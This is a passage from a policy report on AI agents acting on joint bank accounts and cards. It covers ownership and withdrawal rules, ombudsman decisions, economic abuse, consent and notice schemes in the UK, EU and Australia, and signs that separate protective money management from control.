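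| Authorised-user card | The cardholder can spend but usually cannot log in to the account | Spending within the limit, until the account holder removes the card | The account holder's money or credit | The holder agreed to the card, not necessarily to each purchase |
| One partner's own account, opened with a known passcode | Anyone who knows the passcode | Only the named customer may use it | Normally the named customer's | Knowing the passcode does not prove it |

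An authorised user, or "additional cardholder" in the UK, has a card on someone else's account. The account holder normally owes the whole bill and can remove the cardholder at any time. Either can therefore be the abuser, and Bellini's clinic records include both kinds of case.

American law on deposit accounts also separates operating an account from owning what is in it. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Ownership of accounts*, a person whom the owner appoints as an "agent" on an account has no right to the money. (The statute means a human helper, but the same distinction makes sense for software.)

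Using a known passcode to get into a partner's sole account is the clearest case of access without permission. In the UK, someone who knowingly gets into another person's account without authority may commit an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A woman who once gave her husband the code to pay a bill agreed to that payment, but she did not agree to let an agent read her account ever since. He may also have got the code from someone else. One of Royal's interviewees said her father had passed her bank details to her husband because that was how her family did things.

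### What each holder may withdraw

British joint accounts usually let either holder withdraw the full balance. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, quotes Santander's terms in *DRN-4730583*. They allow each holder to operate the account "without the other's approval". In the United States, either holder can also withdraw the money and close the account in most circumstances, according to the CFPB's *A joint checking account owner took all the money out*, though the account agreement or state law may differ.

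Who paid money into a joint account generally makes no difference to the bank. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's 2026 decision *DRN-6311356*, £20,000 was transferred over two days from a joint account held by an older woman and her former partner. Most of the deposits had been her pension. The ombudsman found that Santander had made no error in letting the former partner, "or those acting on his behalf", transfer the money. Two people held power of attorney for him, a formal legal authority that an AI agent does not have. Even so, if a bank accepts an agent's instruction as the holder's own, the holder's right to withdraw would probably cover it.

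### Who owns the money afterwards

A joint account holder may have the right to withdraw money without having the right to keep it. *Joint Bank Accounts* (Weisbord and Sterk, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania man who added his girlfriend to his account. Nine years after they broke up, he deposited a $700,000 inheritance in it and then moved the money to an account of his own. She claimed half, arguing that his deposit had been a gift to her. The court rejected her claim because Pennsylvania, like most states, divides a joint account by each holder's net contribution unless there is clear and convincing evidence that they intended otherwise.

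A holder's net contribution is roughly what she has paid in plus her share of any interest, minus her share of any charges and whatever she has taken out for her own use. Arizona law presumes that spouses have contributed equally unless someone proves otherwise, and District of Columbia law extends this presumption to domestic partners. A minority of states instead presume equal shares for all joint holders, though evidence of what the depositor intended can overturn that presumption too.

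Weisbord and Sterk point out that these rules are hard to apply to years of household spending. An agent with access to old statements could add up the deposits quickly, but it could not tell from a supermarket payment who the food was for. Prosecutors also struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a withdrawal exceeded what the other holder had agreed to.

Few customers are likely to know any of this when they open an account. Weisbord and Sterk opened a series of joint accounts and found that bank staff explained little or nothing about ownership. The written agreements arrived only after the first deposit and generally did not cover the holders' rights against each other. American banks have little reason to explain ownership better, since statutes and contract terms protect them when holders dispute who owns the money.

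Two decisions by Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service seem to conflict on who owns the money in a joint account. In *DRN-1979518*, the ombudsman wrote that joint holders "own and control all the funds equally", whatever their source. In *DRN-4107469*, a man wanted Santander to refund about £75,000 that his former partner had moved out of their savings. The ombudsman refused because ordering a refund would mean deciding that the money was his, which was a matter for a court. The statement in *DRN-1979518* probably describes the holders' rights against the bank and leaves open their rights against each other.

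### When a bank may freeze the account

A bank can usually require both holders to approve withdrawals once one of them reports a dispute. Lawley (2025) says in *DRN-5741897*, an ombudsman's decision on a complaint against Halifax, that the affected customer has to tell the bank about the dispute.

Telling the bank about abuse may not be enough to protect a victim's money. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4853608* concerns a woman who had told Santander that she was a victim of domestic and economic abuse. Branch staff suggested a form that her ex-husband would also have to complete. On 4 January 2023 she asked for a dispute marker, which can take up to two days to take effect, and on 5 January he closed the account. The ombudsman awarded her £250 for poor service but did not order the bank to replace the money. Her ex-husband did not need an AI agent to act within those two days, so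 making agents slower would not have solved her problem.

Banks normally restrict both holders. The HSBC decision, *DRN-1979518*, explains that if one holder could shut the other out, he could empty the account or run up an overdraft that the other would also owe. That is a good reason, but a freeze can also cut off the person who needs the money. In *DRN-4730583*, a man reported a relative for taking a large sum in 2020 and still could not reach the rest in 2024. In *DRN-4853608*, existing direct debits would have continued under the marker, so bills could still have been paid from an account that neither holder could use alone.

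An abuser could also ask for the freeze. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Woman's account caught up in blocked joint accounts* (2015), from New Zealand, a man had all the couple's joint accounts blocked, and his former partner got into financial difficulty. The ombudsman's office thought the bank was right to protect the shared money, though the bank had also mistakenly blocked an account in her sole name. The case summary does not mention abuse.

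Refusing to freeze a joint account can be equally harmful. Royal describes a woman in her late eighties with Parkinson's disease whose husband had left their home under a court order. He kept withdrawing their retirement money and stayed in five-star hotels, while she needed the money for care. The bank called this a "personal conflict". Royal suggests that the bank could have frozen the joint account or helped her move her pension to an account of her own.

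### Overdrafts and drained accounts after separation

In the UK, each holder is normally liable for the whole of a joint overdraft, whoever spent the money. In a 2026 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, *DRN-6033756*, a woman said her former partner had taken her income, including child benefit and her son's disability allowance. TSB would not remove him from the account without his consent, but offered to freeze or close it. She declined because the account had been hers alone for nine years before he joined it. The account went into default, and the ombudsman let the default stand. American account agreements often make each holder liable too.

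Someone who is jointly liable for an account's debts may withdraw money to protect themselves. The Independent's *You can be held to account if a joint bank deal backfires* describes a woman whose husband had arranged a £10,000 overdraft without her knowledge and was drawing on it after their marriage broke down. When branch staff told her they could do nothing, she withdrew £5,000 to stop him borrowing more. Halifax later wrote to her asking for the full amount. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, wants the Consumer Credit Act to include guidance on splitting joint unsecured debts when there is no agreement or court order, according to Which?'s *6 banking changes needed to help victims of financial abuse*.

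A family court may view a withdrawal differently than a bank would. In the United States, judges can treat emptying an account before a divorce as "dissipation", or wasting the couple's property. According to Marble (2026), a law firm's explainer, a spouse who cannot show that the money went to legitimate household spending may face a claim for reimbursement. This is general guidance, and marital property rules differ between states.

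In England and Wales, section 37 of the Matrimonial Causes Act 1973 lets a court stop a spouse from disposing of assets to defeat the other's financial claim, and sometimes undo the disposal. Couples who never married or formed a civil partnership would usually need an ordinary ownership claim, which can succeed even where the bank did nothing wrong. CIFO, the Channel Islands' financial ombudsman, thought one woman might well be entitled to recover money from her former partner, although he had been free to withdraw it. These remedies are all too slow to help someone buy food in the week the money is taken.

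### The same 6,000 in two households

Suppose Daniel and Ruth have $6,000 in a joint account that either can use without the other's approval. One of them tells an agent to move all of it to a personal account and cancel the other's card.

In one version, Ruth gives the instruction. Daniel has threatened her, and she has found a room in another town. She needs money for a deposit, the first month's rent and food, and she is afraid that he will run up an overdraft she would have to repay. In the other version, Daniel gives the instruction because Ruth visited a friend he disapproves of. She has no other money, and he wants to make her ask him for some.

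The instruction and the legal right to withdraw are the same whether Ruth or Daniel makes the request. The bank would probably let either of them transfer the 6,000. It might refuse to let either cancel the card, since the HSBC ombudsman noted that joint holders can generally act for each other but not remove each other's access. Either could cancel the card if it were an authorised-user card on their own account.

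Checking who owns the money would not reliably help and could favour the abuser. Suppose Daniel and Ruth are unmarried and live in a state that divides joint accounts by net contribution. Daniel has contributed 5,000 of the balance and Ruth 1,000, because he has kept her from working. If Ruth empties the account to escape him, she takes 5,000 that is presumptively his, but if he empties it to punish her, he takes only 1,000 of hers. An agent that compared each withdrawal with the user's share would therefore object more strongly to Ruth's withdrawal.

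Consent does not distinguish the two requests either, because neither Daniel nor Ruth has asked the other. Daniel could have asked safely, but if Ruth had asked, she would have revealed that she was leaving. The cases differ in who is afraid, who has other money, and what the transfer is for. An agent cannot learn these facts from the account, and if it asks, Daniel can claim to be the one escaping.

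People who need the money may not want to rely on a court, which could later consider evidence about their reasons. Scott (2023), in *Financial Abuse in a Banking Context*, interviewed a New Zealand woman, "Anna", whose lawyer suggested using a joint credit card to pay NZ$3,000 for a protection order. She refused because she expected her former partner to use it against her. Her fear was reasonable. When she later followed her bank's advice to stop paying the mortgage, he told the court that she was playing games and trying to force a sale of their home.

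### Which holder is instructing the agent?

Banks usually give each joint account holder a separate login, so their records can show whose login was used for a transfer. If a couple share an agent, or one of them has given it the other's login, those records may not show who requested the transfer. For example, a household agent on a tablet may have a single profile, so anyone who picks up the tablet can instruct it.

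This matters in the 6,000 example because the meaning of "my account" and "my partner's card" depends on who is speaking. If the agent mistakes Daniel for Ruth, it could send the money to the wrong person and try to cancel the wrong card. Even if it gets the accounts right, the bank's records could show that the account was emptied using Ruth's login, which Daniel could present as evidence in a divorce.

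Abusers in the clinic records got past every kind of identity check, so an agent could not rely on a fingerprint or voice recognition. A better rule would be to bar shared profiles from authorising large transfers or card changes. The agent could prepare the transfer and leave the holder to approve it in their own banking app. This would catch honest confusion and some impersonation, but it would not stop Daniel from acting under his own name.

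### Safeguards and their cost to someone leaving

Banks and agent providers could issue each account holder separate agent credentials, tied to that holder's identity. Each holder could revoke only their own agent's access, and the record would show whether Ruth's or Daniel's agent had moved the money. This would make it harder for Daniel to blame Ruth, though either of them could still empty the account.

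For someone trying to leave, the cost of separate credentials is fairly small as long as she has a private phone and email address. If Daniel controls her phone, he might set up an agent in her name or read her agent's history and learn her plans. She should also be able to use the account without an agent, so that she does not have to enrol in anything during a crisis. (A later section considers whether the bank should tell the other holder about a new agent.)

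Another option is to limit how much an agent can take from a joint account. It might, for instance, move no more than half the opening balance in a week unless the holder confirmed the rest directly with the bank. The limit should apply to the week's total, not to each transfer. In the example, Daniel could take 3,000 through the agent, which would leave Ruth something to live on.

The same limit would leave Ruth with 3,000 when she needed 6,000, and Daniel might take the other half before she could return for it. Emergency grants would not make up the difference. According to Which?, TSB's fund for people fleeing domestic abuse pays between £50 and £500. Letting Ruth confirm the full transfer with the bank would help, but Daniel could confirm a full transfer too. A limit on agents therefore mainly protects against mistakes and impersonation, because an abuser can still move the money through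 the ordinary app.

Requiring both holders to agree gives the strongest protection against one of them draining the account. It is also the most dangerous option for someone leaving an abuser, who gets a veto. At a workshop held by Royal, a worker from the Sharan Project, which supports survivors, objected to banks asking for the other holder's signature, saying they were "not talking about a reasonable person". Ruth would have to alert Daniel or leave without the money. He could also pressure her into approving his withdrawals.

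Couples would need to choose this setting early. In *DRN-4107469*, the man had asked Santander to require both signatures, but his former partner moved the £75,000 while the bank was processing the change. The ombudsman said the bank should have taken more care once it knew of the dispute, but awarded him only £200.

A less risky version would require both holders to approve large withdrawals but let each withdraw a fixed amount alone every week. If that amount were 500, Ruth could leave with some money without Daniel's approval, and Daniel could not take the whole 6,000 at once. But 500 would not cover many rental deposits, so a bank offering this setting would need specialist staff who could release more to someone fleeing without first contacting the other holder. Staff could misjudge that person's account of the abuse, but they would have much more information than an agent that saw only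 the balance and the instruction.

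## Who should be asked or told when an agent's action affects someone else?

An AI agent should sometimes need the affected person's consent, which means that it waits to act until she agrees. In other cases, notice or a record is enough. Notice means that someone tells her before or after the action, which can go ahead without her agreement. A record means that nobody contacts her, but she can find out later what the agent did and on whose instruction. If Daniel's agent moves £500 out of the joint account, Ruth might have to approve the transfer in her own app, get a text about it, or find it on next month's statement.

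Requiring the affected person's consent before an agent acts can prevent harm, but, like a two-signature rule, it can also give an abuser a veto. Notifying a victim of an agent's action gives her a chance to react. A record of the action comes too late to prevent harm, but it may help her prove what happened, and it is less likely than a message to reveal her own plans to the abuser at the wrong moment.

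### Who should do the asking and telling

The simplest way to get Ruth's agreement is for Daniel, the user instructing the agent, to ask her. The agent can suggest this, and an honest user who had not thought of it may then ask. But the agent cannot verify what Daniel reports back, so it should not treat "Ruth is fine with it" as her consent.

The agent's developer can see the instruction, often in more detail than the bank can, and can make the agent wait. But its only contact details for Ruth may be those Daniel supplies, and he could supply his own. The developer can more easily keep a record of what Daniel asked for and what the agent did.

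The bank normally has contact details for both holders of a joint account and can delay a payment or a change of settings, so it should be responsible for getting consent and giving notice on the accounts it runs. If it applied the same rules to changes made by hand, it would not need to detect whether an agent was involved. Other organisations, such as an employer that receives new bank details for someone's wages, would have to do the same for the changes they handle.

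One instruction can lead to several actions. The law firm Ashurst describes a regulators' paper on "action bundling", in which an agent carries out many legal and commercial steps invisibly in a single flow. If Daniel tells his agent to sort out the family finances and approves the whole plan, the agent should still get Ruth's consent before any step that needs it. But notices may work better combined, because one message listing a lower card limit, a closed card and a new account for the bills would show Ruth more of the pattern than three separate messages.

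### Silent parties in European guidance

European data protection law already covers people whose details appear in someone else's account. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) calls them "silent parties" in its *Guidelines 06/2020 on the interplay of the Second Payment Services Directive* (current version adopted December 2020). The guidelines explain how the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to companies that read payment accounts or start payments through open banking.

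A silent party is a non-customer whose data a payment service processes in order to serve a customer. In the EDPB's example, A uses a service that reads his account, and B has made several payments into that account. The service receives B's account number and the payment amounts, although B has no contract with it. The definition also seems to fit Ruth if Daniel connects an agent to their joint account and she does not use the agent herself, but the EDPB's example does not involve a joint account.

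The service does not need B's consent. Under the GDPR, a company must have a legal basis for using anyone's personal data. The service's basis for using A's data is its contract with A. It can use B's data because it has a "legitimate interest" in carrying out that contract, unless B's interests and rights outweigh that interest. B's reasonable expectations also limit what the service may do. Someone who pays a friend back for dinner might expect the friend's budgeting app to list the payment, but would not expect the app's owner to send her advertising.

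The EDPB says the company cannot use B's data for a new purpose unless EU or national law provides for it. It also says that getting B's consent is "legally not feasible", because the company would have to process B's data to ask, and it has no legal basis for doing that. A developer that searched Daniel's transactions for a way to contact Ruth might have a similar problem, which is another reason to have the bank contact her.

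The guidelines rely mainly on collecting less data, rather than on consent. A service should leave out the silent party's identity and the description attached to a payment if it does not need them. In one example, a customer who wants an overview of two months' spending ticks boxes for the amount, date and recipient of each payment, and the service asks the banks for only those details. This would protect Ruth if Daniel wanted a monthly total for groceries, but much less if he wanted to monitor her, because he could tick every box.

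The GDPR also requires a company to notify a person when it gets her data from another source. The notice must include, for example, how long the company will keep the data and what legitimate interest it relies on. If the company plans to contact her, it must notify her by the time of its first message. If it plans to pass the data to someone else, it must notify her by the time it first shares the data. These duties fall on the company, not on Daniel.

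The guidelines also require that a customer's own agreement to a payment service be freely given, and that nobody force her to use one. If Daniel made Ruth connect her sole account to his agent, her agreement would not meet that standard, but the company would see an ordinary approval. The guidelines apply most directly to monitoring and would not stop Daniel from lowering a card limit.

### Joint accounts under Australia's Consumer Data Right

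Australia gives the second holder of a joint account a direct say in who sees the account's data. Under the Consumer Data Right, a legal scheme, banks and energy companies share a customer's data with accredited companies at the customer's request. The scheme's *Joint account implementation guide* (2025), which the country's competition regulator produced, describes three settings for joint accounts.

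- Pre-approval lets either holder share the account's data alone. This is the default.
- Co-approval requires every holder to approve. Banks may offer this setting but do not have to.
- Non-disclosure stops anyone from sharing the data.

Either holder can choose a stricter setting alone, but both must agree to a looser one. Suppose Daniel and Ruth live in Australia and have never changed the default setting, and Daniel connects an agent from an accredited company to their joint account.

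1. The bank starts sharing the data without asking Ruth.
2. It notifies her as soon as practicable, through the channel it normally uses for her, such as email or text.
3. Her online dashboard shows which company is receiving the data, what it receives and when the permission ends.
4. She can withdraw her approval at any time. The bank then stops sharing the joint account's data under that permission and notifies Daniel that she has withdrawn.

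Ruth has no say beforehand but can end the access once she knows about it, which is a sensible default for ordinary couples. If Daniel is abusive, however, ending the access is a problem because it shows him that she has found his agent. The guide partly addresses this by requiring the bank to warn a customer before she does anything that may trigger a message to the other holder.

Notices may also fail to arrive. Customers can choose to receive them weekly, fortnightly, monthly or not at all. Credit Union SA's *How can the data from a Joint Account be shared* says both holders will receive an email but tells them to check that their notifications are active. An abuser may turn them off, as one did in the American complaints described earlier.

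Under the scheme's rule 4A.15, a bank is not liable for breaking the joint account rules if it considered this necessary to prevent physical, psychological or financial harm or abuse. The bank could let Ruth share the account's data with a debt adviser's app without asking Daniel, telling him or showing it on his dashboard. It could also refuse to share data with Daniel's agent, in which case it should send the company a generic error code that does not reveal that the bank has identified someone as vulnerable. Treasury (2021) described an earlier version of the rules as letting banks treat a joint account as if only one person held it.

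Consumer Data Right's *Vulnerable consumers and preventing harm or abuse* reads the exception as covering any person at risk, not only account holders. If a bank hid Ruth's data sharing from Daniel and later removed the warning flag from her file, the old entries might appear on his dashboard. The rules do not specify what to do in that case, so the article advises banks to consider whether an action would create a real risk of harm, whether or not Ruth still identifies as vulnerable.

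The exception is useful, but it excuses the bank and does not give Ruth a right to secrecy. It also applies only if the bank knows about the abuse. The bank can rely on what Ruth has already told it, so she may not have to explain again, but someone who has told nobody gets the ordinary notices.

People who use an account without owning it have less protection. The account holders can have the bank treat another adult with privileges on the account as a "secondary user", who can then share its data. But a secondary user's dashboard shows only the sharing that she started, and a holder can share the data without her approval. Data Standards Body (2025), which maintains the scheme's technical standards, has considered people with a stake in an account's data who may not count as consumers under the scheme. A woman with an extra card on her husband's account could be one of them.

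A joint bank account's data can be shared only if every holder has online access to some account at the bank. If a husband has kept his wife off online banking, neither of them can connect an agent to the joint account by sharing its data. This requirement helps some survivors and hurts others.

### New rules cover the user's consent

Regulators have begun to address consent in payments made by agents, but so far they have focused on the person who uses the agent. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the British government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new consent rules, because the current checks on a payer's identity are designed for payments started by a human.

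In October, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, planned a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Guidance followed in November. Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept its payments.

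Albu describes no requirement for a firm to seek a second account holder's consent, but a firm could ask about that consent when it checks what consents are in place. The guidance also refers to the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank can foresee that one joint holder may use an agent against the other.

Visa also focuses on the user's authorization. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to verify the user's instruction, keep the agent within the scope of that instruction and preserve records. AP2's mandates likewise record only the user's approval.

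In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) proposes a system in which the user signs a mandate that sorts the agent's actions into those it may take automatically, those that a person must confirm and those it may not take. Only the user signs the mandate, but a bank could adapt the design to send the confirmation request to Ruth when an action affects her. The system records every decision in a log that reveals later tampering. The log can store a code in place of a sensitive detail, so that someone can prove the detail later without showing it to every reader. The system is still under construction and has no test results, and Racioppi accepts that it cannot detect misuse that stays within the mandate's terms.

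### When notice is dangerous and consent is not free

Notifying the affected person helps most when they know nothing about what is happening. If Daniel opens an overdraft or connects an agent that reads every purchase, a text to Ruth may be her only warning. But if Ruth is moving money to pay a deposit on a flat, Daniel could learn from a similar text that she is leaving, how much she has and possibly where she is going.

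Royal, Wiper and Barros Pena (2025) note in *Designing Out Economic Abuse in the UK Banking Industry* that a joint account can reveal a survivor's new, safe address to the abuser. They brought together six survivors and six banking professionals, in two groups, for three design sessions each. How to keep survivors safe emerged as one of the "wicked problems", which have no clean solution. Even so, one of the two ideas the survivors voted to prioritise included requiring both account holders to consent to withdrawals above a set amount. A support worker quoted earlier objected to asking an abuser for his signature. Because the study included only six survivors, it shows that some survivors want this protection, but not that it would be safe for most.

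Nobody seems to have measured how often bank notices protect people from abuse or expose them to it. Like an account alert, a notice fails if Daniel can read Ruth's messages. One that mentions possible abuse may also make him suspect that she has asked for help. Banks should therefore let customers confirm a safe contact method in private and use neutral wording, such as "the limit on your card will change on 14 June".

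Consent has a similar weakness, because an approval given under threat is not agreement, any more than a coerced signature on a loan is. Royal and colleagues also cite research on survivors who did not speak English and could deal with their bank only through the abuser, who interpreted for them. A bank could record a "yes" from a woman who never understood the question. Requiring her approval is still worthwhile because it stops an agent from acting without her knowledge.

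### A graded rule

The rule in this section is this report's own synthesis, not an existing standard. It depends on whose money it is, whether the affected person can undo the action, whether the action cuts off essentials, and whether giving notice is safe.

Whether an action needs consent depends mainly on who owns the money or credit. Nobody should be able to spend money that belongs only to Ruth, or borrow in her name, without asking her. But if the money or credit is Daniel's alone, requiring Ruth's consent would give her control of his finances. Ownership of joint funds is often unclear, so the rule suggested in the last section lets each holder take a fixed amount alone.

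An action counts as reversible only if the affected person can reverse it herself, quickly and at little cost. Ruth can disconnect an agent from a joint account, but she may never recover money that Daniel has spent. If an action would cut off essentials such as food, rent, heating, medicine, a phone or travel to work, the affected person should be told beforehand, because a message that arrives as her card is declined leaves her no time to find another way to pay.

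| What the agent would do | What the affected person should get |
|---|---|
| Spend money that is hers alone, or borrow in her name | Consent, which the bank or lender obtains from her directly |
| Withdraw joint money | A record, up to a fixed weekly amount; above it, her consent or a release by the bank's specialist staff |
| Change a joint account in a way that she can reverse | Notice straight afterwards |
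| Restrict her use of the instructing user's own money or credit | Notice as it takes effect, or in advance if it would cut off essentials |

The bank and the developer should keep a record in every case. Before a notice goes out, the agent or the bank should warn the user who gave the instruction, as Australian banks must. If that user says the notice would be dangerous, specialist staff should decide whether to delay or cancel it. Staff should not be able to waive consent for actions in the first row, because Daniel could then claim to be in danger and have his agent borrow in Ruth's name.

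Connecting an agent to a joint account belongs in the third row. The bank should tell the other holder, because an agent that only reads transactions may leave no other sign. Warning the user beforehand that the other holder will be told would let a survivor connect her agent to an account in her own name instead.

### Lowering the limit on a partner's card

Suppose Ruth has a supplementary card on Daniel's credit card account, and Daniel is responsible for the whole bill. He tells his agent to reduce her card's monthly limit from £600 to £50.

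The credit is Daniel's, so the rule does not require Ruth's consent. If she could refuse, he would have to keep paying for borrowing he wanted to stop. But she cannot raise the limit again herself, and she may depend on the card for food. The bank can see that she uses it at a supermarket every week, but not whether she has other money.

Under the rule, Ruth should therefore get advance notice. The agent tells Daniel that the bank will inform Ruth, and the bank tells her the new limit and when it starts, perhaps seven days later. To protect Daniel in the meantime, the bank could immediately limit the card to what Ruth usually spends on groceries and medicine, say £80 a week. He would then owe at most £80 for that week's new spending, and Ruth would have a few days to find other money or ask for help. If the couple had agreed on the change, she could confirm it and the new limit would start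 at once. The bank should still block a lost or stolen card immediately.

For this to work, the bank must be able to reach Ruth, and the only phone number it has for her may be one that Daniel gave when he ordered the card. The bank could ask supplementary cardholders to confirm their own contact details when they activate their cards. Contacting her directly would give Ruth more than either existing model does, because the European guidelines concern her data rather than her spending limit, and the Australian rules would not give her a say even over the account holder's data sharing.

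Now suppose the account is Ruth's, Daniel has the supplementary card, and she wants to lower his limit before she leaves so that he cannot run up debts in her name. The same rule would give him a week's warning. The agent should tell her this before it submits the change, so that she can speak to the bank's specialist staff instead. They could lower the limit immediately without notifying Daniel in advance. He would still find out when a payment was declined, but she could have the limit lowered on a day when she was already somewhere safe.

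### Notice could still expose a survivor

The strongest objection to the rule is that it depends on knowing whether notice is safe, and often neither the bank nor the agent can know. A survivor who has told nobody about the abuse looks like any other customer. She may lose her chance to leave if specialist staff ask her for proof, but if they accept her word without it, Daniel can make the same claim.

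The possible harms are also very unequal. In an invented example, a bank sends 1,000 advance notices about lower card limits. In 40 cases the notice helps someone find money before her card stops working, and in two it warns an abuser that his partner is leaving. The notices do more good than harm only if exposing a survivor's plan is less than 20 times as bad as leaving someone without money unexpectedly. Many people would say exposing the plan is far more than 20 times as bad, because an abuser may respond with serious violence.

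The warning before each notice reduces this risk only for survivors who see it, understand it and trust the bank enough to call. A cautious bank could begin with notices sent as a change takes effect, which tell the other person little more than a refused payment would. It could then develop advance notice with survivors and test it on a small scale. The drawback is that, until then, some people will learn of a change only when their payment is refused in a shop.

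## How can protective money management be told apart from control?

Protective management means handling another person's money for their benefit, with their agreement or under legal authority. Carers and abusers may both pay someone's bills, lower a card limit or set up purchase alerts. The clearer signs of protection are usually that the person still has money to spend as they like and can end the arrangement without fear. Legal authority is a less reliable sign, because many well-meaning helpers lack it and some abusers have it. An AI agent can check some of these things, but it has to rely on what the user says for much of the rest.

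### Mental capacity and supported decisions

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if a problem with their mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh up the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Others must assume that a person has capacity until there is proof that they do not, and an unwise decision does not count as proof.

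Before anyone concludes that a person cannot make a decision, they must take all practicable steps to help the person make it. This help, often called supported decision-making, might include using pictures or waiting for the time of day when the person is most alert. *LP14*, the official guide for people who manage someone's finances under a lasting power of attorney, gives the invented example of Enid, who has dementia. She can check her change in a shop, but she cannot follow a decision about her shares even after her son Anthony explains it again. Anthony may therefore decide about the shares but not about her shopping. If he told an AI agent that Enid had dementia and the agent blocked her card, she would lose control over shopping decisions she can still make.

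### Attorneys, deputies and benefit appointees

A lasting power of attorney lets a person (the donor) choose someone (the attorney) to manage their money. The donor must have mental capacity when they sign it. Once the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it, the attorney can act, even while the donor still has capacity if the donor wants that.

Attorneys must act in the donor's best interests, keep records and usually keep the donor's money separate from their own. They may use the donor's money for reasonable gifts on occasions such as birthdays, or to charities the donor might have supported. According to the NHS, the Court of Protection can cancel the power of attorney if an attorney makes excessive "gifts" to themselves.

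A donor who has mental capacity can cancel the power of attorney at any time, but must tell the attorney, which may be dangerous if the attorney is an abuser. Divorce normally ends a spouse's appointment but separation does not, so a woman who leaves the husband she appointed years ago could still have him as the legal authority over her accounts.

If someone lacks capacity, the court can make a decision for them or appoint a deputy to make it. The Act favours a single decision by the court over an appointment, and a deputy's powers should be as narrow and short-lived as practicable. The court can require regular reports and a financial guarantee from the deputy. A deputy may not make a decision that they have reason to believe the person can make themselves. American courts appoint conservators to do a similar job, and their powers vary by state.

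A benefit appointee has a smaller role. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can appoint someone to handle the benefits of a person who cannot manage their own affairs. It pays the money to the appointee, who must spend it in the claimant's best interests, according to the government guide *Become an appointee for someone claiming benefits*. In Northern Ireland, the authorities will not appoint anyone just for convenience, or for a claimant who is capable but needs some help, according to nidirect's *Becoming an appointee for social security benefits*. The American equivalent is a representative payee, whom the Social Security Administration appoints.

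Appointees have no power over bank accounts or private pensions, according to Wokingham Borough Council's *Appointee for someone claiming benefits*. A son's letter of appointment would prove to an AI agent that he could manage his mother's benefits, but not her savings. If he kept the benefits or used them to control her, that could be financial abuse, and the disability charity Scope advises claimants to tell the DWP.

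An AI agent cannot be an attorney or a deputy, because the Act limits both roles to adults and trust corporations. An attorney could use an agent to make payments but would presumably remain responsible for them.

### Parents, gamblers and household budgets

Other arrangements need no court or formal document. Parents can cap a young child's spending because they are responsible for the child, and they would normally relax the cap as the child grows up. That authority does not extend to an adult son or daughter, and parents can abuse it even before the child is an adult. The Domestic Abuse Act covers relatives from the age of 16, so a parent's taking a 17-year-old's wages could meet its definition of economic abuse. An agent that gets a request about "my daughter's card" should therefore find out how old she is.

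A voluntary gambling block stops payments to betting companies at the gambler's request. Many British banks offer one, often with a waiting period before the customer can lift it. The block should cover only gambling.

One partner can also run the household budget for both, but this doesn't give them the right to spend money that belongs only to the other. The other partner should be able to see the accounts and reopen any decision.

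### Many honest helpers have no formal authority

Devon Fields Consulting's *Hidden Heroes* (2026) shows how common informal help with money is. Faith Reynolds, a consumer finance expert, led the study, and the cash machine network Link paid for it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, YouGov surveyed 849 UK adults who had helped another adult with banking or money in the previous year. They most often helped a parent (30%) or a partner (26%), typically by checking a balance, helping with an online purchase or making a payment.

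Of these helpers, 54% had no formal authority, 26% said the person they help shares passwords or security codes with them, and 17% log in for that person on their own device. The sample does not represent the whole population, and helpers who exploit someone are unlikely to say so in a survey. Even so, sharing passwords with a helper is common enough that it is weak evidence of abuse.

Using another person's login is poor evidence that a helper lacks authority. About 220 of the helpers had the other person's passwords or codes, and only 87 of those said they had no formal authority. Helpers with power of attorney were more likely than others to have access to passwords, and some asked for a banking app that would let them sign in as themselves. When a bank sees a son using his mother's login, he may be an intruder, or he may have power of attorney and no better way to access her account.

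In *If I Needed Someone*, a report for the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, Lees (2025) found that 22% of people with mental health problems had shared a PIN or online login, which the institute estimates is 1.9 million people. Some people who receive help told Lees that a power of attorney gave away too much control when they only needed help during a bad spell.

A carer's card would often suit them better, because the helper gets a separate card that the account holder can limit or cancel. But Lees found that only seven of 18 banks and building societies advertised one, and only three offered to notify a trusted person about account activity. In the YouGov survey, 5% of helpers had a carer's card.

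### Exploitation can look like help

Someone who exploits an older or ill person may have the same access as an honest helper. One of Lees's respondents trusted somebody to help during an illness and was coerced into handing over thousands of pounds. In *Hidden Heroes*, a man began helping a neighbour whose previous helper had died, and found that the neighbour was paying for someone else's television licence and Amazon account. He doesn't say who arranged this, but small regular payments are easy to miss and could continue for years.

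Cases such as that of the husband who spent the couple's retirement money on hotels, described earlier, show how people exploit older people, but not how often. The large surveys do not show this either, because *Hidden Heroes* surveyed only the helpers, and the 2024 survey of British women missed those whose only abuser was a relative.

Formal authority can make exploitation harder to stop. Experts told Lees that banks felt less able to step in when a helper held a formal power. The Office of the Public Guardian can investigate, but only if somebody notices the problem and reports it. In the YouGov survey, 62% of helpers said nobody else was helping the person, so there may be no one else to notice.

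### Seven signs that separate care from control

The legal limits above and survivors' accounts suggest seven signs for telling protection from control. Nobody appears to have tested them for screening requests, and none is enough alone.

| Sign | Points to care | Points to control | What an agent could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A registered power, a bank's permission or the person's own request | No authority, or a power used beyond its terms | Documents, though a bank's confirmation is better |
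| Free agreement | The person asked for help or could have refused it | They agreed out of fear, or nobody asked them | Whether they approved it, but not whether they felt free to refuse |
| Openness | They can see what the helper does with their money | The helper hides it from them | Whether they receive statements and notices |
| Proportion | The help is no wider than the problem | It reaches into unrelated spending | Whether the instruction fits the reason the user gives |
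| Money of their own | They can spend some without explaining | They need permission for every purchase | Balances and limits on connected accounts, but not cash |
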